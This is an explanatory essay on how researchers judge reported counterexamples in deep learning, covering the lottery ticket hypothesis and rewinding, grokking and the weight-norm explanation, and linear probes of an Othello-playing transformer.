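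"Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods: Random Tickets Can Win the Jackpot" tested tickets chosen without a search. In a ResNet with L layers, the share of weights kept in layer l was proportional to (L − l + 1)² + (L − l + 1), and the weights within each layer were picked at random. This rule favours the early layers, so in a 32-layer network the first layer keeps about 3.5 times the share of the sixteenth. With 90 percent of the weights removed from VGG-19, these random tickets reached 93.77 percent accuracy, compared with 93.66 for tickets from magnitude pruning and 93.70 for the full network. On ResNet-32, random tickets reached 92.97 percent and magnitude-pruned tickets 92.61, both below the full network's 94.62.

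On VGG-19, the existence claim is true but unremarkable, because a randomly drawn ticket also matches the full network. On ResNet-32, neither random tickets nor those found by pruning matched it. Su and colleagues mostly pruned in a single round, which can miss the smallest tickets, but they report that repeated rounds hardly helped.

The checks can detect useful information when a pruned network contains it. Su and colleagues also tested a method that keeps the trained values of the surviving weights and repeats the training schedule. It reached 94.14 percent accuracy on ResNet-32 at the same sparsity, and shuffling the surviving weights within each layer lowered this to 92.38 percent.

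### What the failed searches count against

The lottery ticket hypothesis is an existence claim, so these failed searches don't show that a network has no winning ticket. A 25-round search of ResNet-20, a common test case with about 274,000 weights, examines only 25 subnetworks, and nobody has proved that the rest all fail.

How much a failed search should count depends on how likely it was to succeed if there was something to find. The success on MNIST gave some reason to expect success elsewhere, but no way to estimate the odds on a network a hundred times larger.

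The failures to replicate refute the idea that iterative magnitude pruning finds a winning ticket in any network, whatever the training settings. Gale and colleagues used the phrase "strong counterexamples" about the theory that the subnetworks pruning produces can train from scratch to full performance. The phrase is fair in this sense, because a few subnetworks that can't do so are enough to refute that theory.

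The comparisons with fresh weights and random masks are more informative than the failed searches because they don't depend on how thoroughly anyone searched. They show that in several standard settings neither the original starting weights nor the exact connections gave any advantage. Lucky starting weights are therefore not the general explanation, although they may explain the results for the MNIST network and others trained at low enough learning rates.

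### Rewinding

The search method returns the surviving weights to their values at step 0. In *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) changed only this part. They trained the dense network for k steps, saved its weights, and returned the survivors to those values after each round, which is called rewinding. With rewinding, a ResNet-50 with 80 percent of its weights deleted could start from epoch 6 of 90 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and still match the full network on ImageNet.

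*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019), which replaced that paper, offers an explanation. Training presents the examples in random order, so two runs from the same weights end in different places. To see how much this matters, the researchers trained two copies of a network from step k with different orders, which gave final weights W₁ and W₂. They then measured the error of the mixtures

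αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂

for values of α between 0 and 1. If the error along this line rises less than 2 percentage points above the average of its two ends, the network counts as stable at step k. If it rises more, the two copies have settled in separate regions with worse networks in between.

The table shows when heavily pruned networks became stable and how far they fell short of the full network when they started from step 0.

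| Network and training | Shortfall from step 0 (percentage points) | Stable from |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 0.1 | Step 0 |
| ResNet-20, standard | 3.2 | 0.8% of training |
| ResNet-20, lower learning rate | −0.2 | Step 0 |
| ResNet-20, lower learning rate with warmup | 0.1 | Step 0 |
| VGG-16, standard | 2.8 | 1.6% of training |
| VGG-16, lower learning rate | 0.1 | Step 0 |
| VGG-16, warmup | 0.2 | Step 0 |
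| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 2.4 | 5.5% of training |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 2.4 | 3.5% of training |

The five subnetworks that were stable from the start all matched the full network's accuracy, and the other four did not. When Frankle and colleagues rewound those four to roughly the point where they became stable, they matched too. Stability also explains why a lower learning rate and warmup had helped in 2018, since both make early training less erratic.

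For ResNet-20, stability and full accuracy occurred together only when 13 to 51 percent of the weights remained. Below 13 percent, no rewinding point gave full accuracy. Stability also doesn't guarantee full accuracy, since random subnetworks of LeNet were nearly stable at step 0 but still less accurate than the full network.

### Larger batches

If the search fails because training is unstable, rewinding should not be the only fix. Maene, Li and Moens (2021) tested this in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning* by changing the batch size, the number of examples averaged in each update. Larger batches make the updates less random. With the usual batches of 128 on ResNet-20, the original starting weights did no better than fresh ones. At around 512, the results were mixed. With still larger batches, training was stable and they found winning tickets without rewinding.

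ResNet-20 had seemed to be an exception but turned out to contain winning tickets at step 0, which shows the risk of treating a failed search as a refutation. However, the 2018 definition compares a subnetwork with the full network under the same training procedure, and Maene and colleagues changed the procedure for both, so it is still unknown whether ResNet-20 contains a winning ticket when trained with batches of 128.

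Limited resources allowed only a partial test on ResNet-50. Cutting the learning rate from 0.4 to 0.1 narrowed the shortfall from 2.4 points to 2.0, but it also lowered the full network's accuracy from 76.1 to 72.1 percent. This is weak support for the broader hypothesis that all networks contain tickets and that failure to find one indicates an unstable search. That explanation is still testable, because researchers can measure stability separately. If the search often failed in networks that were stable from step 0, that would be strong evidence against the explanation.

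Maene and colleagues also tested why tickets win, by adding a penalty that pushed each round of training away from the solutions of earlier rounds. The tickets then did no better than networks with fresh random weights, which the penalty hardly affected. The researchers concluded, in line with an earlier proposal by Evci and colleagues, that a ticket succeeds by relearning the solution the dense network had already found. On this view, the starting weights matter because the mask was fitted to their trained values, not because they were a lucky draw. It would therefore be impossible to identify such a ticket before training the dense network. Maene and colleagues limit this conclusion to tickets found by magnitude pruning, since another method might find a different kind.

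### Is the revised claim the same claim?

The first rewinding paper proposed a revised hypothesis. If a dense network reaches accuracy a* in T* steps, then there is a step k ≪ T* and a mask m that keeps only a small fraction of the weights, such that training the surviving weights from their step-k values, m ⊙ Wₖ, reaches at least a* within another T* − k steps.

With k = 0, this is essentially the 2018 hypothesis. The revision is weaker because it also allows other values of k, so a network could satisfy it without containing a winning ticket. The larger k can be, the weaker the claim. If k could be close to T*, the claim would add little to what researchers had known for decades, that trained networks can be pruned. Values between 1 and 6 percent of training are far below T*, but "≪" again sets no limit.

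The two hypotheses also differ in what they would explain. At step k the weights are no longer random, so Frankle and colleagues accept that "winning ticket" no longer fits and call such subnetworks "matching" instead. The revised hypothesis also no longer suggests that a small network could be trained from the very start. But it connects success to something measurable, and Maene and colleagues used that connection to predict a result that rewinding alone would not have suggested.

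The claim with rewinding differs from the original but has kept the same name. *Playing the lottery with rewards and multiple languages* (2019) treats the original procedure as the special case of rewinding to step 0 and uses a later step by default. *Considering Layerwise Importance in the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2023) more carefully gives the procedure a separate name, Lottery Ticket Rewinding. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) still states the hypothesis in its original wording and mentions rewinding as a way to get more stable tickets in deeper networks. A reader could easily mistake the successes of rewinding on ImageNet for evidence of the original claim.

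### The strong version

The strong lottery ticket hypothesis is a separate claim, that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that performs well without training. It has been proved, but the first evidence for it was experimental. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) describes an untrained subnetwork of a Wide ResNet-50 that performed as well as a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet.

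According to *LotteryCodec* (2025), Malach and colleagues proved the claim in 2020 for fully connected ReLU networks, and others later extended it to convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. In Pensia and colleagues' version, pruning a random network can approximate any ReLU network of width n and depth l as closely as desired, if the random network is twice as deep and wider by a factor that grows only with log(nl).

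The reason is that a few random numbers have many possible sums. Suppose the target network has a weight of 0.37 and the random network has weights of 0.62, −0.41, 0.15, −0.24 and 0.90. Keeping only 0.62 and −0.24 gives a sum of 0.38. Five numbers have 32 subsets, ten have 1,024 and twenty have over a million, so a modest number of random weights can get very close to any target.

This theorem does not settle the 2018 hypothesis, because it compares a large random network with a smaller trained one, whereas the 2018 claim compares a network with its own subnetworks. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the theorem would help only if a much smaller network, small enough to meet the theorem's size requirement, were just as accurate. The theorem also gives no practical way to find the subnetwork. Because it involves no training, it does not explain why some sparse networks train well and others badly.

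### Where the hypothesis stands

Recent assessments differ. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, conclude that the evidence strongly indicates the hypothesis holds broadly. They include the proof by Malach and colleagues in that evidence, which is generous because the proof concerns the strong version. They also consider the hypothesis impractical, since finding a ticket still requires training the full network first, and they quote Frankle's 2023 remark, "I really don't think people should be working on lottery tickets". *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) is more cautious, which seems right for step 0 in large networks. It describes the lottery ticket hypothesis as "still a hypothesis" with substantial but not universal support.

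The role of the initial weights is also unsettled. Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found winning tickets in Bayesian networks, which learn a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single one. The relative importance of the mask and the initial weights to those tickets varied from model to model.

*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on pretrained language models works when it updates only a random subset of the weights, provided the subset is large enough. This resembles the result for random tickets on VGG-19, but it does not test the 2018 claim because these models start from trained weights.

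Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, used a toy model to study what a ticket preserves. Their networks, typically with 16 or 32 hidden neurons, learn whether a logical formula is true. The formula is true if at least one of its clauses, such as "A and B and C and D", is true. A neuron can detect this clause if its effective weights for all four variables are positive. With random signs, all four are positive in 1 case out of 16, and only one is wrong in another 4 out of 16. Training tends to correct the one wrong sign, except on neurons that already serve too many clauses.

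In one run, the full network was right 97.8 percent of the time. Keeping a quarter of the weights and resetting them to their initial values gave 85.6 percent accuracy before any retraining, because the choice of which weights to keep had already created many of the right patterns. Retraining raised this to 96.3 percent. The same pattern often ended up on a different neuron than in the full network. Bebchuk and Shavit therefore think that a ticket preserves a set of promising starting points rather than the job of any particular neuron. On this account, the initial weights matter after all, but Bebchuk and Shavit claim to have shown this only for small networks that compute logical formulas.

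## Did grokking without weight decay refute the weight-norm explanation?

Grokking without weight decay shows only that weight decay is not necessary for grokking. In some of the networks that grok without it, the weight norm also rises, which refutes the claim that the norm has to fall but not the idea that the norm matters. Researchers later held the norm at different fixed values and found that it strongly affects how long grokking takes.

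### What weight decay does

Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. In grokking, the loss on unseen data (the test loss) falls long after the loss on the training data. In Nanda and colleagues' main experiment, the transformer had memorized its training examples by about 1,400 passes through the data but did not generalize until around 10,000.

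At every step of that experiment, weight decay multiplied each weight by 0.999. On its own, this would halve the weight norm in about 700 steps. But the rest of training keeps restoring the weights that help fit the data, so mainly the others shrink. Weight decay is a form of regularization, which is anything in training that discourages a network from merely fitting its training data.

### The explanations and their limits

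For *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark trained networks while holding the weight norm at a series of fixed values, and plotted the losses against the norm. The training loss made an L shape, high at small norms and near zero above a certain value. The test loss made a U shape, with its lowest point at a norm they call w_c. Well above w_c, a network can therefore fit the training data without generalizing. If weight decay is the only regularization and shrinks the weights by a fraction γ per step, a network that starts at norm w₀ reaches w_c after about

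t ≈ ln(w₀ / w_c) / γ

steps. Starting from twice the right norm with γ = 0.001 takes about 690 steps. With a tenth of the weight decay it takes 6,900, and with none the network never arrives.

Omnigrok tested the weight-norm explanation on a small network trained to imitate another network. When its initial weights were doubled, the network generalized only with weight decay, and the number of steps it took was inversely proportional to the strength of the decay. Holding the weight norm at 0.8 times its usual starting value also removed almost all of the delay before generalization on modular addition.

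Liu and colleagues did not claim that weight decay is necessary for grokking. They allowed that implicit regularization, a side effect of the training method, might lower the weight norm instead. One of their networks, which predicted a property of molecules, started with weights three times the usual size and grokked with weight decay set to zero. They took this as a sign of implicit regularization.

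Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, made narrower assumptions. In their setting, training minimizes

cross-entropy + constant × ½ × (weight norm)².

Cross-entropy is the standard loss for choosing among fixed answers. The network gives each candidate answer a score, and the loss depends on how far the correct answer's score leads the others. With two candidates and a lead of s, the loss is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), which is 0.127 for a lead of 2 and 0.018 for a lead of 4. Larger scores therefore keep lowering the loss even when every answer is already right. They usually need larger weights, which the second term penalizes.

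Suppose a network can reach a lead of 4 either by memorizing, with a norm of 10, or by a general method, with a norm of 6. The penalties, before multiplying by the constant, are 50 and 18, so training gradually shifts towards the general method, which Varma and colleagues call more efficient. If the network also learns the general method more slowly, it memorizes first and groks later.

Memorizing becomes less efficient as the training data grows, because the network has to store each new example, while the general method stays equally efficient. Below some critical amount of data, memorizing should therefore be the more efficient of the two. Varma and colleagues tested this by taking networks that had already learned modular addition perfectly and continuing to train them on fewer examples. Below the critical amount, test accuracy fell to almost zero, and the strength of the weight decay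 made practically no difference. They knew of no earlier report of this "ungrokking", so it is good evidence for their account under the conditions they assumed.

They also said the biggest limitation of their explanation was that Power and colleagues, among others, had already seen grokking without weight decay. They concluded that the explanation was incomplete but not incorrect, and speculated that some other effect of training also favours the general method.

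Nanda and colleagues reported that their one-layer transformers did not grok without regularization. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, could replace weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute values of the weights could not. The main text limits this result to "our networks", but an appendix heading calls regularization "necessary for grokking", which reads like a claim about all networks.

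Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, trained a two-layer transformer on modular division without weight decay or any other explicit regularization. It learned its training examples within about 300 steps and began to generalize after 100,000. They attributed the late generalization to the Adam optimizer, which divides each weight update by the recent size of the gradient plus a small constant ε. This makes steps large even when gradients are tiny, but a larger ε limits the effect. If the gradient is 10⁻⁷, raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ makes the step about 90 times smaller.

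Late in training, the norm of the network's last layer repeatedly grew fast and then levelled off, just as the training loss spiked. Thilak and colleagues called these cycles slingshots and found that, without explicit regularization, grokking happened almost only at the start of a slingshot. With Adam's ε set to 10⁻⁵, the network had no slingshots and did not generalize within 500,000 steps. They also saw no slingshots with plain gradient descent, which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient.

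### A network whose norm rises

Researchers had therefore known from the beginning that networks could grok without weight decay, but those cases did not rule out the weight-norm explanation, because implicit regularization could have lowered the norm instead. Thilak and colleagues had seen a norm grow, but only in the last layer, and slingshots might also act as regularization. A clearer test had to use a simpler optimizer and measure the norm of all the weights.

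In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden neurons to add modulo 23, using 90 percent of the 529 possible questions. They used plain gradient descent, no weight decay and squared error. Unlike cross-entropy, squared error does not keep falling as scores go beyond their target. The network still grokked, and its weight norm rose during training. Most other moduli they tried gave the same curves, and the result agrees with earlier work by Gromov.

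They judge grokking by the delay between the training loss falling and the test loss falling, because the loss guides training. In tasks with continuous answers, accuracy also depends on how close an answer must be to count as correct. They also plot accuracy for modular addition, where this problem does not arise.

### Late feature learning

Kumar and colleagues explain the delay by features that the network learns late. Early in training, a network can behave almost like a linear model:

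f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

w₀ stands for the initial weights, and ∇f(w₀, x) lists how strongly the output for an input x responds to each weight at the start. As long as the formula holds, that list stays fixed, so the network only recombines the features it started with. Researchers call this lazy training.

Large initial weights make training lazier. Consider a network with a single weight w and output w². If w starts at 10 and the output has to rise by 2, w only needs to grow to about 10.1, and the linear formula is almost exact, giving 101.99 instead of 102. If w starts at 0.1, the same rise takes w to 1.42, and the formula gives 0.27 instead of 2.01. On this account, the enlarged weights in *Omnigrok* delayed generalization by making the network lazy, not because solutions that generalize must have a small norm.

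The main example is a task that Kumar and colleagues could analyse mathematically. The network has to learn ½(β · x)², where x is a list of D random numbers and β is a fixed direction. Each neuron measures the input along its own direction to get a number h, then outputs h + (ε/2)h². (This ε is unrelated to Adam's.) When ε is small, the linear part dominates, so the lazy network first fits the training examples with a linear function. A linear function cannot predict a purely quadratic target on new inputs, so the test loss rises.

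Later, the neurons line up with β, some pointing along it and others against it. Adding the outputs of two opposite neurons gives

(h + (ε/2)h²) + (−h + (ε/2)h²) = εh²,

so the linear parts cancel and the test loss falls. The weight norm rises in this task too.

A network that stayed lazy would need on the order of D² examples to learn the target, while one that learns features needs on the order of D. For D = 100, that is roughly 10,000 examples versus 100. If the number of examples is in between, the network can generalize only once it has learned features.

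If laziness causes the delay, it should be possible to change the delay without changing the weight norm. Kumar and colleagues did this by multiplying the network's output by a constant. A larger constant makes training lazier, because the network can then fit the data with smaller changes to its weights. Lowering the constant eliminated grokking in the imitation task from Omnigrok, on handwritten digits, and in Nanda and colleagues' transformer. This is better evidence for their explanation than the rising norm, which shows only that the weight-norm explanation is wrong in some cases.

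Kumar and colleagues' explanation also has an exception, because the transformer still groks even though it stops behaving like a linear model early in training. They therefore describe the transition out of lazy training as sufficient for late feature learning, but not necessary.

### Which claims failed

| Claim | Effect of Kumar and colleagues' networks |
|---|---|
| Grokking requires weight decay | Refuted, though earlier cases had already done so |
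| Grokking requires the weight norm to fall | Refuted |
| Large initial weights can cause grokking | Not refuted, but explained differently |
| Under cross-entropy with weight decay, networks grok because the general method is more efficient | Not tested |
| Without explicit regularization, networks trained with Adam grok when slingshots begin | Not tested |
| Nanda and colleagues' transformers do not grok without regularization | Not tested |

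Kumar and colleagues present their networks as counterexamples to both Omnigrok and the efficiency account. The networks do contradict Omnigrok's general claim that a network has to come down to a particular norm. But the efficiency account assumes cross-entropy and weight decay, and their networks had neither. A rising norm also doesn't show that the method that generalizes was less efficient. Efficiency depends on the norm each method needs to produce the same outputs, and memorizing might have needed an even larger norm to reach the same training loss.

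The confusion is partly due to how Varma and colleagues presented their work. In the abstract, they propose without qualification that grokking occurs when the general solution is slower to learn but more efficient. They state their assumptions about the loss and weight decay only later, in the section on notation. Someone who had read only the abstract would reasonably think that grokking without weight decay counts against their explanation.

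A two-layer network that adds modulo 23 is a central case for explanations of grokking, because researchers developed those explanations largely to account for small networks that learn modular arithmetic. The weight-norm explanation therefore can't be defended on the grounds that these networks are small. A defender of linear representations in language models, by contrast, can question whether a small recurrent network is relevant to that claim.

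### Later exceptions

*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* cites several more results against the weight-norm explanation. In 2024, Golechha found that networks trained on handwritten digits and film reviews grokked without weight decay while their norm increased, so the exception is not limited to arithmetic. In 2025, Notsawo and colleagues found that regularization towards properties other than a small norm, such as having few non-zero weights, can drive grokking while the norm grows, and that extra depth can induce grokking without explicit regularization. Minegishi and colleagues found sparse subnetworks that generalized faster than dense networks with the same norm, so the norm alone does not determine the delay.

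*When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025) also claims to refute grokking's link to weight decay and falling norms, but its evidence is weaker. The network learned addition modulo 107 from only 20 percent of the questions, without weight decay and with a rising norm, but it was also trained on the outputs of a network that had already grokked addition modulo 113. Without this teacher, and with 30 percent of the questions, a network with weight decay grokked within 15,000 steps and one without it did not. The experiment shows that a network can generalize with a rising norm if a teacher helps it, but this reveals little about what ends the delay in ordinary grokking.

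Singh and colleagues also draw on work by Prieto and colleagues (2025), which suggests that weight decay helps mainly by limiting rounding errors. Softmax, the usual way to turn scores into probabilities, raises e to the power of each score. If the correct answer scores 17 higher than the only alternative, the alternative's term is e⁻¹⁷, or about 0.00000004, times the correct answer's. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 1 + 0.00000004 rounds to 1, so the loss becomes exactly zero and much of the signal for further learning disappears. Weight decay can prevent this by keeping the scores small.

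StableMax, an alternative to softmax, replaces eˢ with s + 1 for scores of zero or more. Scores of 17 and 0 then give the correct answer a probability of 18/19, or about 0.95, so the network can keep learning. If rounding errors stopped Nanda and colleagues' networks from grokking without weight decay, that failure is not evidence that the weight norm has to fall for grokking to occur. But rounding may not be the whole reason, because Singh and colleagues used StableMax, and their network without weight decay or a teacher still did not grok in the time they allowed.

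### Holding the norm fixed

In freely trained networks, grokking seemed to occur at a characteristic norm, but the exceptions suggested that the norm did not matter. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (June 2026) describes an experiment designed to reconcile these findings.

The researchers trained two-layer networks without normalization layers on modular addition, with weight decay. For addition modulo 59, the weight norm at the moment of grokking was close to 55 and varied by only 1 to 2 percent when they changed the amount of training data. They then repeated the training from the same initial weights, but once the network had memorized its examples, they rescaled all the weights by the same factor after every step to hold the norm at a chosen value. The table shows the median time to grok over 16 runs.

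| Norm relative to its usual value at grokking | Norm | Steps until grokking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 |

The networks grokked at whatever norm the researchers held them at, so grokking does not require the norm to fall to a particular value. But the delay grew steeply. If ρ is the norm relative to its usual value at grokking, the delay T follows

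T ∝ e^(7.5ρ),

so a norm 10 percent higher multiplies the delay by e^0.75, or about 2.1. For the four moduli they could use to fit the curve, the exponent ranged from 7.1 to 7.9, and the differences were small enough to be chance.

The formula holds only over a limited range. It predicts about 41,000 steps for the last row of the table, well above the measured time. With the smallest modulus, 31, networks held at 0.85 did not grok within the time allowed, so a norm can also be too low.

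Several checks support a causal reading. Holding the norm at its usual value caused hardly any delay, so the repeated rescaling itself did not cause the delays. Rescaling the weights once also had little effect, because training soon brought the norm back. The evidence is clearest for high norms. At low norms, the networks grokked no faster than networks with stronger weight decay, so the speed-up may just be the effect of regularization. No setting of weight decay produced the long delays seen at high norms. Raising the learning rate eightfold shortened the delay by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2, a much smaller effect than that of the norm.

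None of the networks held at 1.30 grokked within 20,000 steps. In an earlier report, the same researchers had stopped at that point and concluded that a high norm prevents grokking. When they trained for 30,000 steps, most of the networks grokked. Networks without weight decay could also have failed to grok because training ended too early, since a run that is stopped too soon looks like one that would never generalize.

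### Normalization layers and other tasks

Many networks contain normalization layers, which rescale the activations to a standard size. Doubling the weights just before such a layer barely changes its output, so the total norm is a poor guide to how the network behaves. In a one-layer transformer with normalization, the total norm at grokking drifted by about 15 percent when the researchers changed the amount of data. Fixing the norm of any one group of weights changed the delay before grokking by only up to about a factor of two.

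Removing the normalization layers brought the effect back, stronger than in the original networks. The transformer needed 718 steps at 0.85 times its usual norm, 6,608 at the usual norm and 73,966 at 1.15 times. The exponent is about 15, so a norm 10 percent higher multiplies the delay by almost five. The exponential form may therefore be fairly general among networks without normalization, but the value 7.5 is not.

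The effect also depends on the task. In sparse parity, the network has to work out which few of its inputs matter and whether an odd or even number of them are on. Holding the norm high in this task had the same effect as using weaker weight decay, so the experiment, unlike the one on modular addition, could not separate the effect of the norm from that of regularization.

### An apparent threshold

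*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, March 2026) varied depth, architecture, activation function and weight decay on addition modulo 97, but did not control the norm directly. Manir and Rupa found that weight decay mattered most. The table shows their results for four-layer networks trained by gradient descent with momentum, with three runs per setting.

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Average delay in steps |
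|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | None within 400,000 |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 | Could not memorize the training data |

Manir and Rupa conclude that too little weight decay prevents generalization. But the delays grow steadily as weight decay gets weaker, so the networks in the first row might well have grokked after 400,000 steps. The study also didn't test a weight decay of zero, so it doesn't conflict with Kumar and colleagues' result.

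Manir and Rupa also recorded the typical size of a weight at the moment of grokking, and it was similar in five networks of the same width, between 0.016 and 0.025. Two of these networks, which differed only in their activation function, grokked at almost the same norm, although one took 54,000 steps after memorizing and the other took 180,000. From this they infer that the general solution becomes accessible below a certain norm, and that the activation function affects only how soon the network reaches that norm.

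The experiment with fixed norms explains the same pattern without a threshold. As weight decay lowers the norm, the time a network would need to grok at its current norm falls exponentially. This time is very long at a high norm but soon becomes short as the norm falls, so most networks grok within a narrow range of norms. Recording the norm at grokking could not have distinguished this explanation from a threshold. Distinguishing them required holding the norm above the supposed threshold and waiting long enough.

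### The claim that remains

The exceptions changed the weight-norm explanation from a claim about what grokking requires to a claim about how fast it happens. In networks without normalization layers that learn modular addition with weight decay, keeping the norm higher delays grokking. Another network that groks while its norm rises would not refute this, because it might have grokked sooner at a lower norm. A controlled comparison would count against it if changing the norm did not change the delay.

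It is still unclear why the norm has this effect. Kumar and colleagues' explanation fits, since a higher norm should make a network lazier and delay the learning of features. To test it, researchers could hold the norm at 1.15 times its usual value and reduce the constant that multiplies the output. If the extra delay disappeared, laziness would explain the norm's effect; otherwise, the norm would also be acting in some other way.

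## How can one tell whether a reported counterexample is real?

A reported counterexample can be false even if the researchers measured everything correctly. For example, researchers initially concluded that a high weight norm prevents grokking. Their measurements were accurate, but they wrongly assumed that 20,000 steps of training were enough to tell. Every test of a claim about neural networks relies on such assumptions.

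### The Duhem–Quine problem

Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that physicists never test a hypothesis on its own. A hypothesis H leads to a prediction O only together with auxiliary assumptions A₁ to Aₙ, for instance about how the instruments work:

(H and A₁ and … and Aₙ) → O

When a prediction fails, at least one of the hypothesis and the assumptions used to derive the prediction must be false, but the result does not show which. In 2011, physicists at the OPERA experiment in Italy reported that neutrinos from CERN had arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. Either relativity was wrong or one of the team's assumptions was. The team later found a loose fibre-optic cable in its timing system.

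In 1951, the philosopher W. V. Quine extended Duhem's point from physics to all beliefs. He argued that one can keep any belief, whatever the evidence, by changing enough others. In practice the problem is less severe, because researchers can often test an auxiliary assumption separately, as the OPERA team did by checking its cables.

Counterexamples in interpretability usually depend on four assumptions:

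- The researchers have named the feature that the network actually uses.
- The probe or intervention works as intended.
- The network has finished training.
- The result would be similar with different random initial weights.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

The best-known counterexample to fail for the first of these reasons came from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs then change colour.

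In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million randomly generated Othello games. It saw only lists of moves, with no information about the rules or the board, and had to predict a legal next move. Its top choice was illegal 93 percent of the time before training and 0.01 percent after. A network trained without any games that open with the move C5, about a quarter of all possible games, did almost as well, so the original network had not simply memorized games.

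Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20 percent of squares in every layer, not much better than on an untrained network. A small non-linear probe was wrong on only 1.7 percent in the best layer. The researchers concluded that the network's representation of the board was non-linear "in an essential way".

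Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) examined the same network in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, but their probes classified each disc as the current player's ("mine") or the opponent's ("yours").

| Probe | What it had to read | Accuracy in the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | Black, white or empty | 98.7% |
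| Linear | Mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

A single disc shows why the wording matters. Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc is black if m and t are equal, and white if they differ. If we plot (m, t), the black cases are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the white cases are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two colors, and the best one gets three of the four cases right. A non-linear probe can calculate |m + t|, which is 2 for black and 0 for white. The non-linear step can therefore happen in the probe, even if the network stores m and t as directions.

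Interventions supported the new description. Li and colleagues had flipped a disc in the network's internal board by repeatedly adjusting the activations until their non-linear probe gave the desired reading. The network's moves then averaged 0.12 errors per position when checked against the altered board, compared with about 2.7 without the intervention. Nanda and colleagues achieved 0.10 errors by adding a single vector to the activations in each layer.

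Li and colleagues correctly found that a linear probe cannot read whether a disc is black or white from this network. But their conclusion was wrong because they assumed that the network classifies discs by colour, as a spectator would. A player only needs to know which discs are their own and which are their opponent's, because the rules are the same for both sides.

Anyone defending the linear representation hypothesis could answer any counterexample the same way, by redescribing the feature so that it becomes linear. Nanda and colleagues themselves describe a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects. It represents distance non-linearly, but it linearly represents squared distance, which Newton's law of gravity uses. A new description therefore needs support beyond making the feature linear. The description of the Othello network in terms of "mine" and "yours" has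 such support, because those directions control the moves, and some attention components respond only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. Nobody has found a comparable description of the onion code.

A probe can also mislead by reading information that the network does not use. According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a linear probe can read the board from a one-layer Othello network, but interventions indicate that this network does not use that information to choose its moves. Interventions on a four-layer network indicate that it does use the information.

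### Maps that can match any algorithm

Li and colleagues' probe was fairly simple. A more flexible tool can appear to find a representation that the network does not have. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved an extreme version of this for causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm.

One of their tasks is to decide whether two pairs are both equal or both unequal, written (a = b) = (c = d). An algorithm could work out whether a = b and whether c = d, and then compare the results. To test whether a network does this, researchers train an alignment map, an invertible function that converts the activations into new coordinates, some of which represent whether a = b. They copy those coordinates from a run on one input into a run on another, convert everything back into activations and let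 the network finish. The network passes if its output always changes as the algorithm's would.

The map is usually a rotation, as in Csordás and colleagues' search for linear subspaces. Sutter and colleagues proved that if any invertible function is allowed, then under fairly mild conditions any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. The most important conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, in every layer, each possible answer has some activations that lead to it.

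The proof relies on maps that work like lookup tables. Even if the network has only memorized the answers, each input has its own activations, so a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input and look up whether a = b. After the swap, the map only has to convert the new coordinates into activations that lead to the desired answer, and the conditions guarantee that these exist. The network therefore passes the test without computing whether a = b.

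The theorem shows that such a map exists but doesn't show that training will find it, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. In one task, a language model must name the recipient in a sentence. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the answer is Juana. A flexible non-linear map perfectly matched an algorithm for this task to untrained models with random weights. It could also match the algorithm to trained models too small to have learned the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model that could do the task.

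The success of a flexible map is therefore very weak evidence of a non-linear representation. Anyone claiming to have found one should at least repeat the analysis on an untrained network. When Li and colleagues did this, their non-linear probe was wrong on at least 25 percent of squares, so its success on the trained network depended on something learned in training. Testing the map on new kinds of input also helps. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear map failed when they tested it on different names from those used to train it. Specifying the form of the representation in advance is also better, because a form such as an onion code, with one vector per symbol and a scale for each position, is much less flexible than an arbitrary function.

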